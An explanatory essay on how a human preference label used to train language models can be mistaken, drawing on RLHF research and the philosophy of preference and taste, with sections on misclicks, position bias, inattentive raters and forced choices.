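# What it means for a human preference label to be mistaken

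## What is a preference label, and what could it be wrong about?

A preference label is a person's recorded choice of one response over another, used to train or evaluate a language model. The person, called a rater (also an annotator, labeler or crowdworker in research papers), reads a prompt and two responses to it, then records which response is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train the model to produce the kind of response that raters pick. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

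Preference labels are most useful where nobody can write a test for quality. A program can check the answer to a maths problem. But people have to judge whether a story is engaging, because no program can verify its creativity, pace or plot (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

Researchers often call preference labels noisy or wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much noise several public datasets contain. For the datasets that rely on human raters alone, the estimates range from 3.58% to 47.77%. Pan and colleagues did not go back to the raters, but counted the labels that Cleanlab, an open-source software library, flagged as suspect. They assume that a "true preference" stands behind every recorded label, and define noise as the probability that the two differ. The definition doesn't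 specify whose preference this is or what makes it true. To test their method, they deliberately flip some labels in three datasets and treat the original labels as the ground truth, even though they had suspected some of those labels of being corrupt.

A label can only be wrong relative to a standard it was supposed to match. There are at least four possible standards, and they sometimes conflict.

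### From a click to a trained model

Labelling procedures differ between projects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) showed raters four responses and asked for the best one. It used comparisons partly because people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained numerical scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt and encouraged ties. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons.

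More recent projects mostly show raters two responses side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters pick the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has raters spend 10 to 15 minutes on two long reports, after which they must choose one. Wang and colleagues use a scale from -3 to +3 without a zero, plus an option for "neither response is valid". Their raters may search the internet to check claims but may not consult a language model.

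When several people judge the same pair, someone has to merge their answers. Wang and colleagues collect three to five labels per pair and average the three that agree most. If even those three lie far apart, they discard the pair, on the ground that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. Somebody made a mistake if raters missed something, but perhaps nobody did if the task was too subjective, and the filter does not distinguish between these cases.

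The next step in the standard process is to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts it until the responses raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links the difference between two scores to the probability that a rater chooses one response over the other. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

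The reward model applies what it learns from a limited number of human choices to prompts that no one has labeled. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement learning stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A label about one question can therefore affect answers to many others. If raters often pick the longer response, the reward model may learn to score long responses highly wherever they occur.

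Some developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same goal, high reward without too much drift, and shows how to rewrite the reward in terms of the language model itself. A response's implied reward then depends on how much more probable the model makes it than the original model did. This lets developers train the language model directly on the preference labels. Each update makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected response higher. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that almost all of his analysis of what raters are doing also applies to such methods. This is expected, since they start from the same human choice.

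Both methods normally use the rater's choice, and sometimes its strength, but not the reason for it. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* ask for a justification of one to three sentences, but the researchers use it only for auditing and quality control. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the process assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that merging the labels of raters who disagree recovers a true signal.

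### Labels that have an answer key

Other labels name the animal in a photo. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures long used to train and test image recognition, has many of these, and a good number are wrong. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check 13,450 of ImageNet's wildlife pictures, and about 12% had the wrong label. In the class "black-footed ferret", an endangered and mostly nocturnal species, only 2 of the 50 pictures were labelled correctly, and almost all the others showed domestic ferrets in people's houses. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which also drew on an expert, reports frequent confusion between weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets.

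We can see what went wrong here without a theory of error. The animal belonged to a species before anyone labelled it, so an ecologist can correct the label without knowing who gave it, what that person had in mind, or what instructions they had received. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts did find 11.5% of the wildlife classes unclear. For instance, which birds count as a "kite" depends on the speaker's dialect. But where the class is clear, an ecologist can tell from the picture whether the label is correct.

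A preference label has no obvious fact to be checked against. "B is better than A" might be a claim about the two responses, a report of what the rater likes, or the result of applying a rule from the instructions, and each would have to be checked differently. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons lacked "unambiguous ground truth", especially when two responses were similar. When they labelled some of the four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They had designed the task, so misunderstanding it is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

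Such labels may still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since one user may want detail while another finds the same answer too wordy. The same passage lists common sources of error in preference data, including the choice of a fluent but wrong answer. Both remarks are plausible, but accepting both requires specifying what a mistaken label is wrong about.

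### Four standards of correctness

A standard of correctness is whatever a label must match to count as right. The first candidate is the rater's own preference. Under this standard, a label is right if it records what the rater preferred when giving it. It suits projects meant to learn what different people like. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose their preferred response from a set of four, and found that preferences varied widely within each country. They give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to affirm their faith, others would want a secular reply, and either choice can accurately record the person's preference.

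The second candidate is the guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters how to compare responses. By this standard, a label is right if it follows them, even if the rater would have picked a different response for personal use. Guidelines can change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a choice that followed one set of instructions could violate the other.

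The third standard is the facts about the responses, such as whether a response gives the right date or contains code that runs. These facts do not depend on the rater. By this standard, a label is mistaken when the choice depends on a false belief about them, for example when the rater picks a response because they believe it is accurate, but it is not.

The last is reflective judgment, which is what the rater would prefer after getting the relevant information and thinking it over. To be correct by this standard, the label has to match a choice the rater has not made yet and may never make.

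The raters' role partly determines which of these a developer should care about. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' own judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority.

### An invented example: bread in the fridge

This invented case is simple enough to judge by all four standards. A user asks a chatbot whether bread keeps longer in the fridge. Response A says in two sentences that it doesn't, because bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. Response B says over several paragraphs, in a confident and friendly tone, that cold slows staling as it slows most kinds of decay, and it recommends the fridge. The rater picks B.

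On staling, A is right and B is wrong. Bread goes stale largely because its starch slowly recrystallises after baking and takes up water, which makes the crumb firmer. This happens faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature. For *Impact of Storing Condition on Staling and Microbial Spoilage Behavior of Bread* (2021), Alpers, Kerpes and colleagues kept loaves from a German bakery in plastic bags for ten days and measured the force needed to compress the slices. Wheat bread firmed by 0.41 newtons per day at 8 °C and by 0.29 at room temperature. The margins of error almost touch, but the gap was clearer for a rye and wheat sourdough, which firmed by 1.38 newtons per day at 8 °C and by 0.92 at room temperature. *What is the best way to store bread?* (2022), from Britain's Quadram Institute, likewise reports that rolls in sealed bags went stale faster at 3 to 5 °C than at room temperature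 or in the freezer.

Bread can go mouldy as well as stale, and the fridge prevents mould. Alpers and colleagues saw none on refrigerated loaves in ten days, while wheat bread in the same kind of bag at room temperature grew visible mould by day four or five. A user worried about mould would therefore have reason to use the fridge, which A does not mention. Wrapping also matters. Wheat bread in a perforated paper bag on the counter dried out and firmed even faster than bread in plastic in the fridge. "Keeps longer" is therefore ambiguous, and A is correct but incomplete. But both responses discuss only staling, with the same wrapping in the fridge and on the counter, and what B says about staling is false.

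A rater could plausibly choose B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fluent wrong answers and the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful, and B is both longer and more fluent.

The dataset now contains one more entry: this prompt, B chosen, A rejected. Quite different things could have happened to produce it.

The rater may have meant to click A but clicked B. They had read both responses, knew A was right and preferred it, but the buttons were close together and it was late in the shift.

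Or the rater may have meant to click B, although the project's guidelines require a true response to always rank above a false one. The rater may have forgotten the rule, or remembered it and not applied it.

Most food lasts longer in the cold and B gave a plausible explanation, so the rater may have believed B and thought A contained the mistake. In that case, they wanted the accurate answer and picked the one they thought was accurate.

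Perhaps the rater would pick A instead if they spent ten minutes reading a page on how bread goes stale and then compared the responses again.

Finally, the rater may have been an experienced baker who noticed B's error at once but still liked B better, because B was warm and thorough and A was curt.

Some of these stories can be true together. A rater who believed B may also have been working under guidelines that put truth first, and so unknowingly broken them. Such a rater would not necessarily switch to A after reading up on the subject. That depends on how much of B's appeal came from its claims about bread and how much from its style.

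## Is there ever a wrong answer to "which do you prefer?"

The baker who saw B's error and still liked B better does not seem to have made a mistake. If the question was which response they preferred, they answered it truthfully. It is tempting to extend this to every label, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A preference label reports the rater's preference.
2. Preferences are neither true nor false.
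3. A sincere report of one's own preference cannot be wrong.
4. So no sincere label is mistaken.

The word "sincere" excludes raters who click at random to finish sooner. If the argument is right, no other rater could be wrong, including the one who picked B because they believed the fridge keeps bread fresh. The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold for every sincere label.

### What a click can express

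A click on B can mean "I prefer B", "B is better" or "B fits the instructions better", and one of these can be true while the others are false. The baker prefers B, but might admit that A is the better answer and that A better fits guidelines that put truth first.

What a preference label means depends partly on the question raters were asked. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets whose raters answered different questions. MultiPref raters compare two responses and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. HelpSteer2 raters separately score each response's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtract one score from the other. If a rater gives A a 3 and B a 4, the researchers count this as a slight preference for B. But the rater only said that B was more helpful, and might personally have preferred to receive A.

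"I prefer B" and "B is better" are different claims, though they can sound equivalent. The philosopher Max Kölbel illustrates the difference in *Faultless Disagreement* (2003). On Monday, someone believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and that they prefer Matisse. They look at some paintings on Tuesday, and by Wednesday they no longer think Matisse is better. They can then say that their belief about the painters was false but their belief about their own preference was true, because they did prefer Matisse on Monday. Similarly, a rater who picks B on Monday and reads about staling on Tuesday may think on Wednesday that "B is better" was false all along, even though it is still true that they preferred B on Monday.

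The same difference appears in ordinary conversation. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) points out that someone can answer "Apples are delicious" with "No, they aren't, they're bland!" The same "no" would be a strange reply to someone who had only said that they like the taste of apples. This gives a rough test for labels. If a second rater could sensibly object "No, A is better", the label is a claim about the responses. A project that lets a reviewer overrule labels must be treating the labels as claims of this sort, since a reviewer can't overrule what someone else likes.

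"B fits the instructions better" is even further from a report of taste. It is a claim about how well a text follows a set of rules, and a sincere rater can get it wrong, just as an honest referee can misjudge an offside. Ouyang and colleagues asked for this kind of judgment, rather than for what the raters liked, when they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The first premise is therefore true only of labels that express "I prefer B". The other two premises need testing even for those.

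### Can a preference be true or false?

The classic defence of the second premise comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argued that a belief can be false because it represents something, whereas a passion, his word for desires and emotions, represents nothing and so cannot contradict the truth. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In this view, preferring a warm falsehood to a curt truth is not contrary to reason either.

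Hume allowed two senses in which we can call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a false supposition, or the person may choose means that will not achieve what they want. Even then, he thought, the fault strictly speaking lies in the judgment, not the passion. But the passion tends to disappear when the person gives up the mistaken judgment. Hume gives the example of wanting a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent. When someone convinces him that it doesn't, he writes, "my longing ceases".

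Raters can go wrong in both ways. A rater who wanted an accurate answer about bread, and picked B because they believed it, relied on a false supposition. A rater who wants accuracy but picks the longest response, taking length as a sign of care, has chosen a poor means. Hume would find nothing wrong with either rater's desire for accuracy. But a choice comes from beliefs as well as desires, so there is a mistake behind these labels even if Hume is right that preferences are never false.

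A model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this dependence exact. In the model, a person places a fixed value on each way the world might be. An option's utility is the average value of the outcomes it could lead to, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. Learning a fact changes the probabilities but not the values.

Take a rater who values a warm, true answer at 10, a curt, true one at 7, a warm, false one at 2 and a curt, false one at 0. (These numbers are invented.) The rater is 80% sure that the fridge slows staling, in which case B is true and A is false. The utilities are then:

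- B: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
- A: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.4

The rater picks B by a wide margin. Then they learn that bread goes stale faster in the fridge. B's utility drops to 2 and A's rises to 7, so the rater now prefers A, although they value warmth and truth as much as before.

The baker, by contrast, already knew that B was false, so their choice can only mean that they value a warm, false answer above a curt, true one. No further fact about staling would change their mind. To criticise this choice, we have to appeal to something other than the baker's own beliefs and values, such as the guidelines or the interests of the user who asked.

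On Hume's picture, a preference is something like thirst. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks this is often the wrong comparison. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four things people mean by "prefer", three of which could describe a rater. One is a comparison of enjoyment, as when Hausman says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food. Another is a choice, which is all a waiter is asking for with the question of whether a customer would prefer soup or salad. The third is an evaluation. When Margaret Thatcher expressed a preference for one policy over another, she was saying which she judged superior, not which she enjoyed more.

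A partial evaluation ranks the options in one respect, while a total evaluation ranks them by everything the person considers relevant. In Hausman's example, Thatcher might have objected to government health care on ideological grounds but favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. She would have had to weigh these grounds against each other to reach a total ranking. Hausman notes that this takes more thought than comparing enjoyment does and leaves "more room for mistakes".

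Comparing two chatbot responses can require the same kind of weighing. B has the better tone, while A is more accurate and shorter. Suppose a rater believes that truth matters most in answers to practical questions and knows that B is false, but still picks B because its friendly style swayed them. This rater has weighed the considerations badly by their own standards, even though they have no false belief about bread. The baker has not necessarily made this mistake, because warmth may matter more to them.

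Hausman believes that preferences in economics are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, describes them as "more akin to judgements than feelings". We can ask people for the reasons behind a judgment, and those reasons may turn out to be poor. In *Some mistakes about preferences*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Hausman argued against the idea that preferences are matters of taste and inappropriate to assess rationally.

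Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economists neither use Hausman's concept nor need an explicit definition of preference. Lehtinen is more sympathetic, but doubts how Hausman handles an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which an airline passenger lowers the window shade so that the person in the next seat can play a silly computer game. Sen thinks people can do this out of commitment, against their own preference. Hausman replies that the passenger accepts the rules of courtesy, so lowering the shade is what he most prefers, all things considered. Lehtinen finds it implausible that the passenger preferred this.

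Raters can easily end up in the passenger's position. Suppose the baker likes B but clicks A because the guidelines put truth first. The baker prefers B in the everyday sense and clicked A out of duty, but prefers A in Hausman's total sense, which covers everything the baker took into account, including the guidelines. A developer who wants to learn what people like needs the everyday sense, because a total preference may reflect the developer's own instructions.

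Whatever economists should mean by "preference", judging two long answers to a practical question is often more like comparing policies than like a dog choosing its dinner. To that extent, a rater's preference can be criticized in a way that thirst can't.

### Can a sincere report be wrong?

The third premise is that people cannot be wrong about their own preferences when they report them sincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to understand an answer to "what do you prefer?" One is to treat it as behaviour, like taking an apple from a bowl. On this view the answer can't be a false report, but only because it isn't a report, and so the first premise fails.

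The other way is to treat the answer as an introspective report. People have privileged access to their own minds, but that access can be imperfect, and they can also misreport what they find. Someone who says "tea" when they meant "coffee" is not lying but has still given the wrong answer, and so has a rater who meant to click A and hit B. Even Hausman, who ties choice closely to preference, makes an exception for "a blunder in execution". If a rater had no preference until asked for one, there may be nothing for the report to describe.

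The premise is most convincing for enjoyment. If a rater says the first of two poems gave them more pleasure, and clicked the button they meant to click, it is hard to imagine evidence that could show they were wrong.

### Disagreeing without a mistake

Someone could still defend the conclusion without treating labels as reports of preference. Perhaps the label does claim that B is better, but "better" works like "tasty". One person finds sardines tasty, another doesn't, and neither has made a mistake. If raters' disagreements are like this, no rater has to be wrong.

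The philosopher Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In one of his examples, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the matter. It seems that each could have exactly the view she ought to have.

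Kölbel then sets out a short proof that this is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. So if it is a mistake to believe something untrue, one of them has made a mistake. The proof doesn't depend on anything about painting, so it would apply to any disagreement.

Realists accept the proof. In the blunt version of their view, either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a difference we all observe. People assume that someone has made a mistake when they disagree about how many others are in the room, but not when they disagree about sardines. In a milder version, one of the two has a false belief, but both formed their beliefs properly. Hu (2020) defends a view of this kind in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, and Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement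 and Aesthetic Realism* that realism can accommodate the faultlessness we find in disputes about taste. Kölbel finds the milder version puzzling because, if both people have all the relevant information and reason flawlessly, it is unclear what could make one of their beliefs false.

Milder realism would imply that when careful, well-informed raters disagree about which of two poems is better, some of their labels are false. No audit could find these labels, because the raters did nothing wrong that an auditor could point to. This idea of error may be coherent, but a developer could not use it.

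Contextualists avoid the proof by denying that the two people contradict each other. On their view, "apples are delicious" roughly means that apples taste good to the speaker, so one person can truly say it while another truly denies it. As MacFarlane points out, this leaves no more disagreement between them than there is between a man who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". Yet people do answer "Wrong!" to claims about what is delicious, and think they are disagreeing. Kölbel, who calls this view indexical relativism, objects that it removes the difference between believing that Matisse is better and believing that one prefers him.

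Some contextualists reply that speakers in a conversation share a standard, so "delicious" means delicious by the standard of that conversation. MacFarlane answers that people also disagree across conversations. At ten he said that fish sticks were delicious, and he now disagrees with his younger self, though the two never had a conversation. Raters who label the same pair usually work apart, so they have no conversation to supply a standard. Guidelines could supply one if they define "better" in enough detail. Two raters who disagree would then be disagreeing about the same thing, but at least one of them may have misapplied the definition.

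Relativists, including Kölbel and MacFarlane, try to keep both the disagreement and the lack of fault. Kölbel proposes that the same claim can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. On this view, people are mistaken when they believe something that isn't true from their own perspective, so Olivia and Felicity can contradict each other without either making a mistake.

MacFarlane argues that relative truth is not enough for disagreement. Suppose Abe says that apples are delicious and Ben denies it. If we judge each claim by its speaker's taste, both are accurate, and there is again no conflict. MacFarlane therefore makes accuracy depend on the taste of whoever is assessing the claim. Someone who likes apples should count Abe's claim as accurate and Ben's denial as inaccurate, and someone who dislikes them should do the reverse. Nobody can count both as accurate, so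 Abe and Ben really disagree.

On this account, an audit of preference labels would look odd. If a label favoured the chattier of two sound responses, a developer who dislikes chatty answers could correctly call it inaccurate, and the rater could correctly call it accurate. Arguing might change one person's taste, but neither would have found an error that the other should have avoided.

The debate remains open. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* reports that philosophers have taken such cases as evidence both for and against each of realism, contextualism and relativism. Which view is right matters less for preference labels than one might expect, because even Kölbel's defence of faultless disagreement has limits. Faultless disagreement is impossible on some subjects. If one person correctly believes there are 25 chairs in the room, nobody else can correctly believe there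 aren't. Some disagreements about taste also involve a mistake. Kölbel imagines Bob, who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Seeing a picture of her might change his mind.

The rater who believed B is in a similar position to Bob. Whether bread goes stale faster in the fridge is a factual question, like the number of chairs, even if the choice between the responses is partly a matter of taste. Even a relativist about taste can accept that if two raters disagree about the responses because they disagree about staling, one of them has made a mistake.

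### Where the intuition is right

Many disagreements between raters don't involve such a mistake. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of them and sorted the disagreements by cause. The table gives the share they attributed to some of these causes. A single disagreement could have several.

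| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

In some of the examples, it is hard to imagine how either choice could be wrong. One user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and received two sets of verses. Another asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one response of 356 words and another of 53. A rater who likes to see all the considerations will want the long one, and a rater in a hurry will want the short one. Both raters can be right if the project asked which answer they prefer.

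Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than their errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the examples. When three of them independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A rater might choose the longer response out of a taste for detail or a belief that longer answers are more likely to be correct, and the label would be the same either way.

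Differences between people's labels that don't come from error are called human label variation. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that researchers too often treat all variation as noise, although some of it comes from subjectivity or from questions with several plausible answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) apply the idea to preference data in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself"). They define an annotation error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misunderstanding of the instructions or a technical problem with the interface. They hold that human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity in the task and real differences between people, "cannot and should not be eliminated".

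On this definition, whether a label is an error depends on the reason behind it. This seems right, but it makes the distinction hard to apply, because a dataset usually records the label without the reason. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating error from variation remains difficult, and cite work in which raters' explanations helped with the problem but did not fully solve it.

Labels can also vary for reasons other than taste. In an older labelling task that Xu and colleagues describe, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. 82 said it follows, 17 said the sentence leaves it open, and one said the two statements conflict. Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to different readings of how "electronics" relates to "technological advances". Similarly, raters may disagree about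 two responses because the user's request was unclear and each response answers a different reading of it.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples is less clear-cut. A user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response says no, and the other says the question remains open. Two raters chose differently, which Xu and colleagues count as variation in preferences about content. That may be right if one rater simply likes direct answers. But if the raters disagreed about whether the question is open, their disagreement was not about taste, and one of them may have been wrong.

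The rater who believed B is also hard to classify. They read both responses carefully, understood the instructions and clicked the button they meant to, so none of the invalid reasons that Xu and colleagues list applies. Xu and colleagues do count differences in how much weight raters give factual accuracy as variation, but that describes the baker, who cared less about accuracy than about warmth. The rater who believed B may have cared about accuracy most, but had the facts wrong.

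The "no wrong answer" argument is a sound warning against inferring a mistake from a disagreement. Two raters who both know how the fridge affects bread might be asked which answer they would rather receive. If one picks A because it is short and the other picks B because it is friendly, neither label needs correcting, and a developer who throws one away loses information about what people like. If the second rater had instead picked B because they believed its false claim about bread, the dataset would contain the same two labels. If three more raters picked B because they shared that belief, B would win by four votes to one, and the rater who had the facts right would look mistaken.

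## When does a label fail to say what the rater preferred?

A slip is a label that differs from what the rater preferred when giving it, as when a rater prefers A but B ends up in the dataset. Even someone who thinks that preferences can never be wrong has to accept that a slip is an error. We can call it a mistake without knowing anything about bread or the guidelines.

The rater is usually the best judge of whether they made a slip. If the screen showed both responses and the recorded choice a second later, a rater who had hit the wrong button would probably see the error at once. The screen needs to show both responses because *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that raters rarely noticed when the next page showed only the response they had rejected and called it their choice.

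### Wrong buttons and reversed scales

In the simplest case, the rater accidentally presses the wrong button. The rater made the error, though small buttons placed close together make it more likely.

A rater can also use a scale backwards. On the scale from -3 to +3 that Wang and colleagues use, high numbers favour the second response, so a rater who assumes the opposite will reverse every label. They won't notice by looking at the number, because it is the one they meant to enter. Wang and colleagues guard against this by describing each option in words and asking for a reason of one or two sentences, which would expose a reversed label if anyone compared the two.

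Misclicks are hard to count because they look like any other label, but researchers can check whether raters favour one position on the screen. If the order is random, the better response should appear equally often in each position, so if raters choose one position more often, something other than content affected their choices.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other, while they work. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and a programmer who wants neither can keep typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. They chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, even though the order was random.

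Tab is the easier keystroke, so Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing it by reflex. They concluded that choosing the top suggestion was not automatic, because the median user took 6 seconds to accept it and 9 to accept the bottom one. But 6 seconds is also enough time to read the top suggestion, decide it will do, and ignore the other. Consistent with this explanation, users who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were similar, as they would if they were comparing them, but users who chose the top one did not.

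A programmer who accepts the first adequate suggestion has pressed the right key, because they wanted some working code and got it. The researchers then counted the keypress as a vote that this code was better than the alternative, which the programmer may never have considered. The mistake is in the researchers' interpretation, and the programmer would notice it only if someone explained how the keypress was counted.

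If every voter had a firm preference, about half should have preferred the top suggestion. At least 36 of every 100 votes would then have gone against the voter's preference. The real number could be much lower, because many users may have been indifferent and some who preferred the bottom suggestion may not have voted. Random ordering keeps the comparison between models fair because each model gets the top position equally often, but it doesn't correct individual labels.

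People show almost no preference for one position in some datasets where comparing responses is the whole task. Wang and colleagues' dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has an average label of -0.003 across 40,476 pairs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that when the order was random, people picked the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it over 60% of the time. These results reveal little about other errors, because misclicks in both directions cancel out, and a rater who flipped a coin or reversed the scale would also produce an even split.

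### Is a misreading a slip?

Suppose a rater knows that bread goes stale faster in the fridge, but skims response B and reads "slows staling" as "speeds up staling". They think both responses are correct and pick B because it is friendlier.

The rater did prefer B to A when they clicked B, although they wanted a friendly response that warns against the fridge and B is not that response. One could argue that this is a slip because the label attaches their preference to the wrong text. But if the screen asked "Did you mean to choose B?", they would say yes. They would change their answer only after rereading B.

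It seems better to count misreadings as factual mistakes. A misreading changes the rater's preference, and the label records that changed preference accurately. This is also true when a rater misreads the prompt and thinks the user asked about mould. After a slip, the label doesn't match the preference. The distinction is useful in practice because a confirmation screen can catch a misclick but not a misreading. Misreadings are usually the rater's fault, though a cramped layout can contribute.

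Raters can also misjudge a response they have read correctly. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo mixed in some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and raters had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression that affects their more specific judgments. If so, the labels are distorted, but they still match what the raters thought.

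### Answering without reading

A rater who clicks without reading has no preference between the two responses. The label is still wrong by the rater's own standard, because it records a preference that doesn't exist, and the rater knows they are at fault.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) gives a simple model of this behaviour, meant for ordinary chatbot users, who may take less care than full-time raters. Let *p* be the probability that a perfectly attentive user picks the first response. Each user also has an attentiveness η (the Greek letter eta) between 0 and 1. The probability that this user picks the first response is then:

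1/2 + η × (*p* − 1/2)

If *p* is 0.9, a user with η = 1 picks the first response 90% of the time, one with η = 0.5 picks it 70% of the time, and one with η = 0 chooses at random. The developer has to infer η from the user's labels. The formula uses the same *p* for everyone, so a careful user with unusual tastes could look like a careless one.

Attention checks detect random answers more directly. The planted responses in the study by Hosking and colleagues also served as attention checks, and raters scored them below the other response more than 97% of the time. If someone clicking at random fails half of these checks, fewer than 6% of the answers were random. However, Hosking and colleagues recruited only people with perfect approval ratings on earlier tasks. Off-topic responses are also easy to spot, so someone who read only the first line of each response would pass the checks and could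 still guess on the other comparisons.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a higher but less specific figure. It removed 151 of 972 judgments, about 16%, for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. An incomplete pair may not be the rater's fault, so the share of careless answers was probably smaller.

### Forced choices

A rater may like two responses equally. If the form offers only A and B, either answer will misreport that preference. The rater can see the problem before clicking but can't avoid it, so the interface is at fault.

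Ties are common when raters can report them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) counted them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the median pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, rising to 21.1% among closely matched models. Without a tie button, these voters would have had to pick a side or leave. The tie rate is only a rough guide to how many false preferences forcing a choice would create, since some people may press "tie" to avoid thinking about a hard comparison.

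Xu and colleagues argue that ties are not noise, because people do not always rank one thing above another. They also distinguish ties from disagreement, since raters who all choose "tie" are all indifferent. A forced choice erases this distinction, because two indifferent raters who pick at random will choose different responses half the time and appear to have opposite preferences.

A published label can also be a tie when raters had no option to enter one. The scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has no zero, but Wang and colleagues average three labels and round to the nearest whole number. If two raters slightly prefer the second response (+1) and one slightly prefers the first (-1), the average is 1/3 and the published label is 0. The three raters may have been indifferent but forced to choose, or they may have had real but opposed preferences. Wang and colleagues publish the pairs labeled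 0 but don't train reward models on them.

Pressing raters to choose may be useful, because people who would call two responses equal may have a slight preference that they notice only when asked. *SAM Audio* (2025), which is about isolating individual sounds in recordings, offers some support. Its raters scored two outputs side by side. When the researchers added a preference question as a tie-breaker, the gap between the scores grew by about 0.15 points on average, and raters agreed with each other more. If the question had only led raters to invent differences at random, agreement should have fallen. But they may all have relied on the same superficial cue, and comparing sounds may be unlike comparing long texts.

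*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids forced choices by offering raters "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". But with the last option, a rater who is sure that both responses are wrong gives the same label as one who cannot judge them.

### Saying what the employer wants to hear

Some raters know what they prefer but report something else. Suppose a project asks raters which response they would rather receive. The baker prefers B but clicks A, guessing that the developer cares about accuracy. This label is insincere. If the guidelines had told raters to put truth first, the same click would have been honest, because the baker would have been answering a different question.

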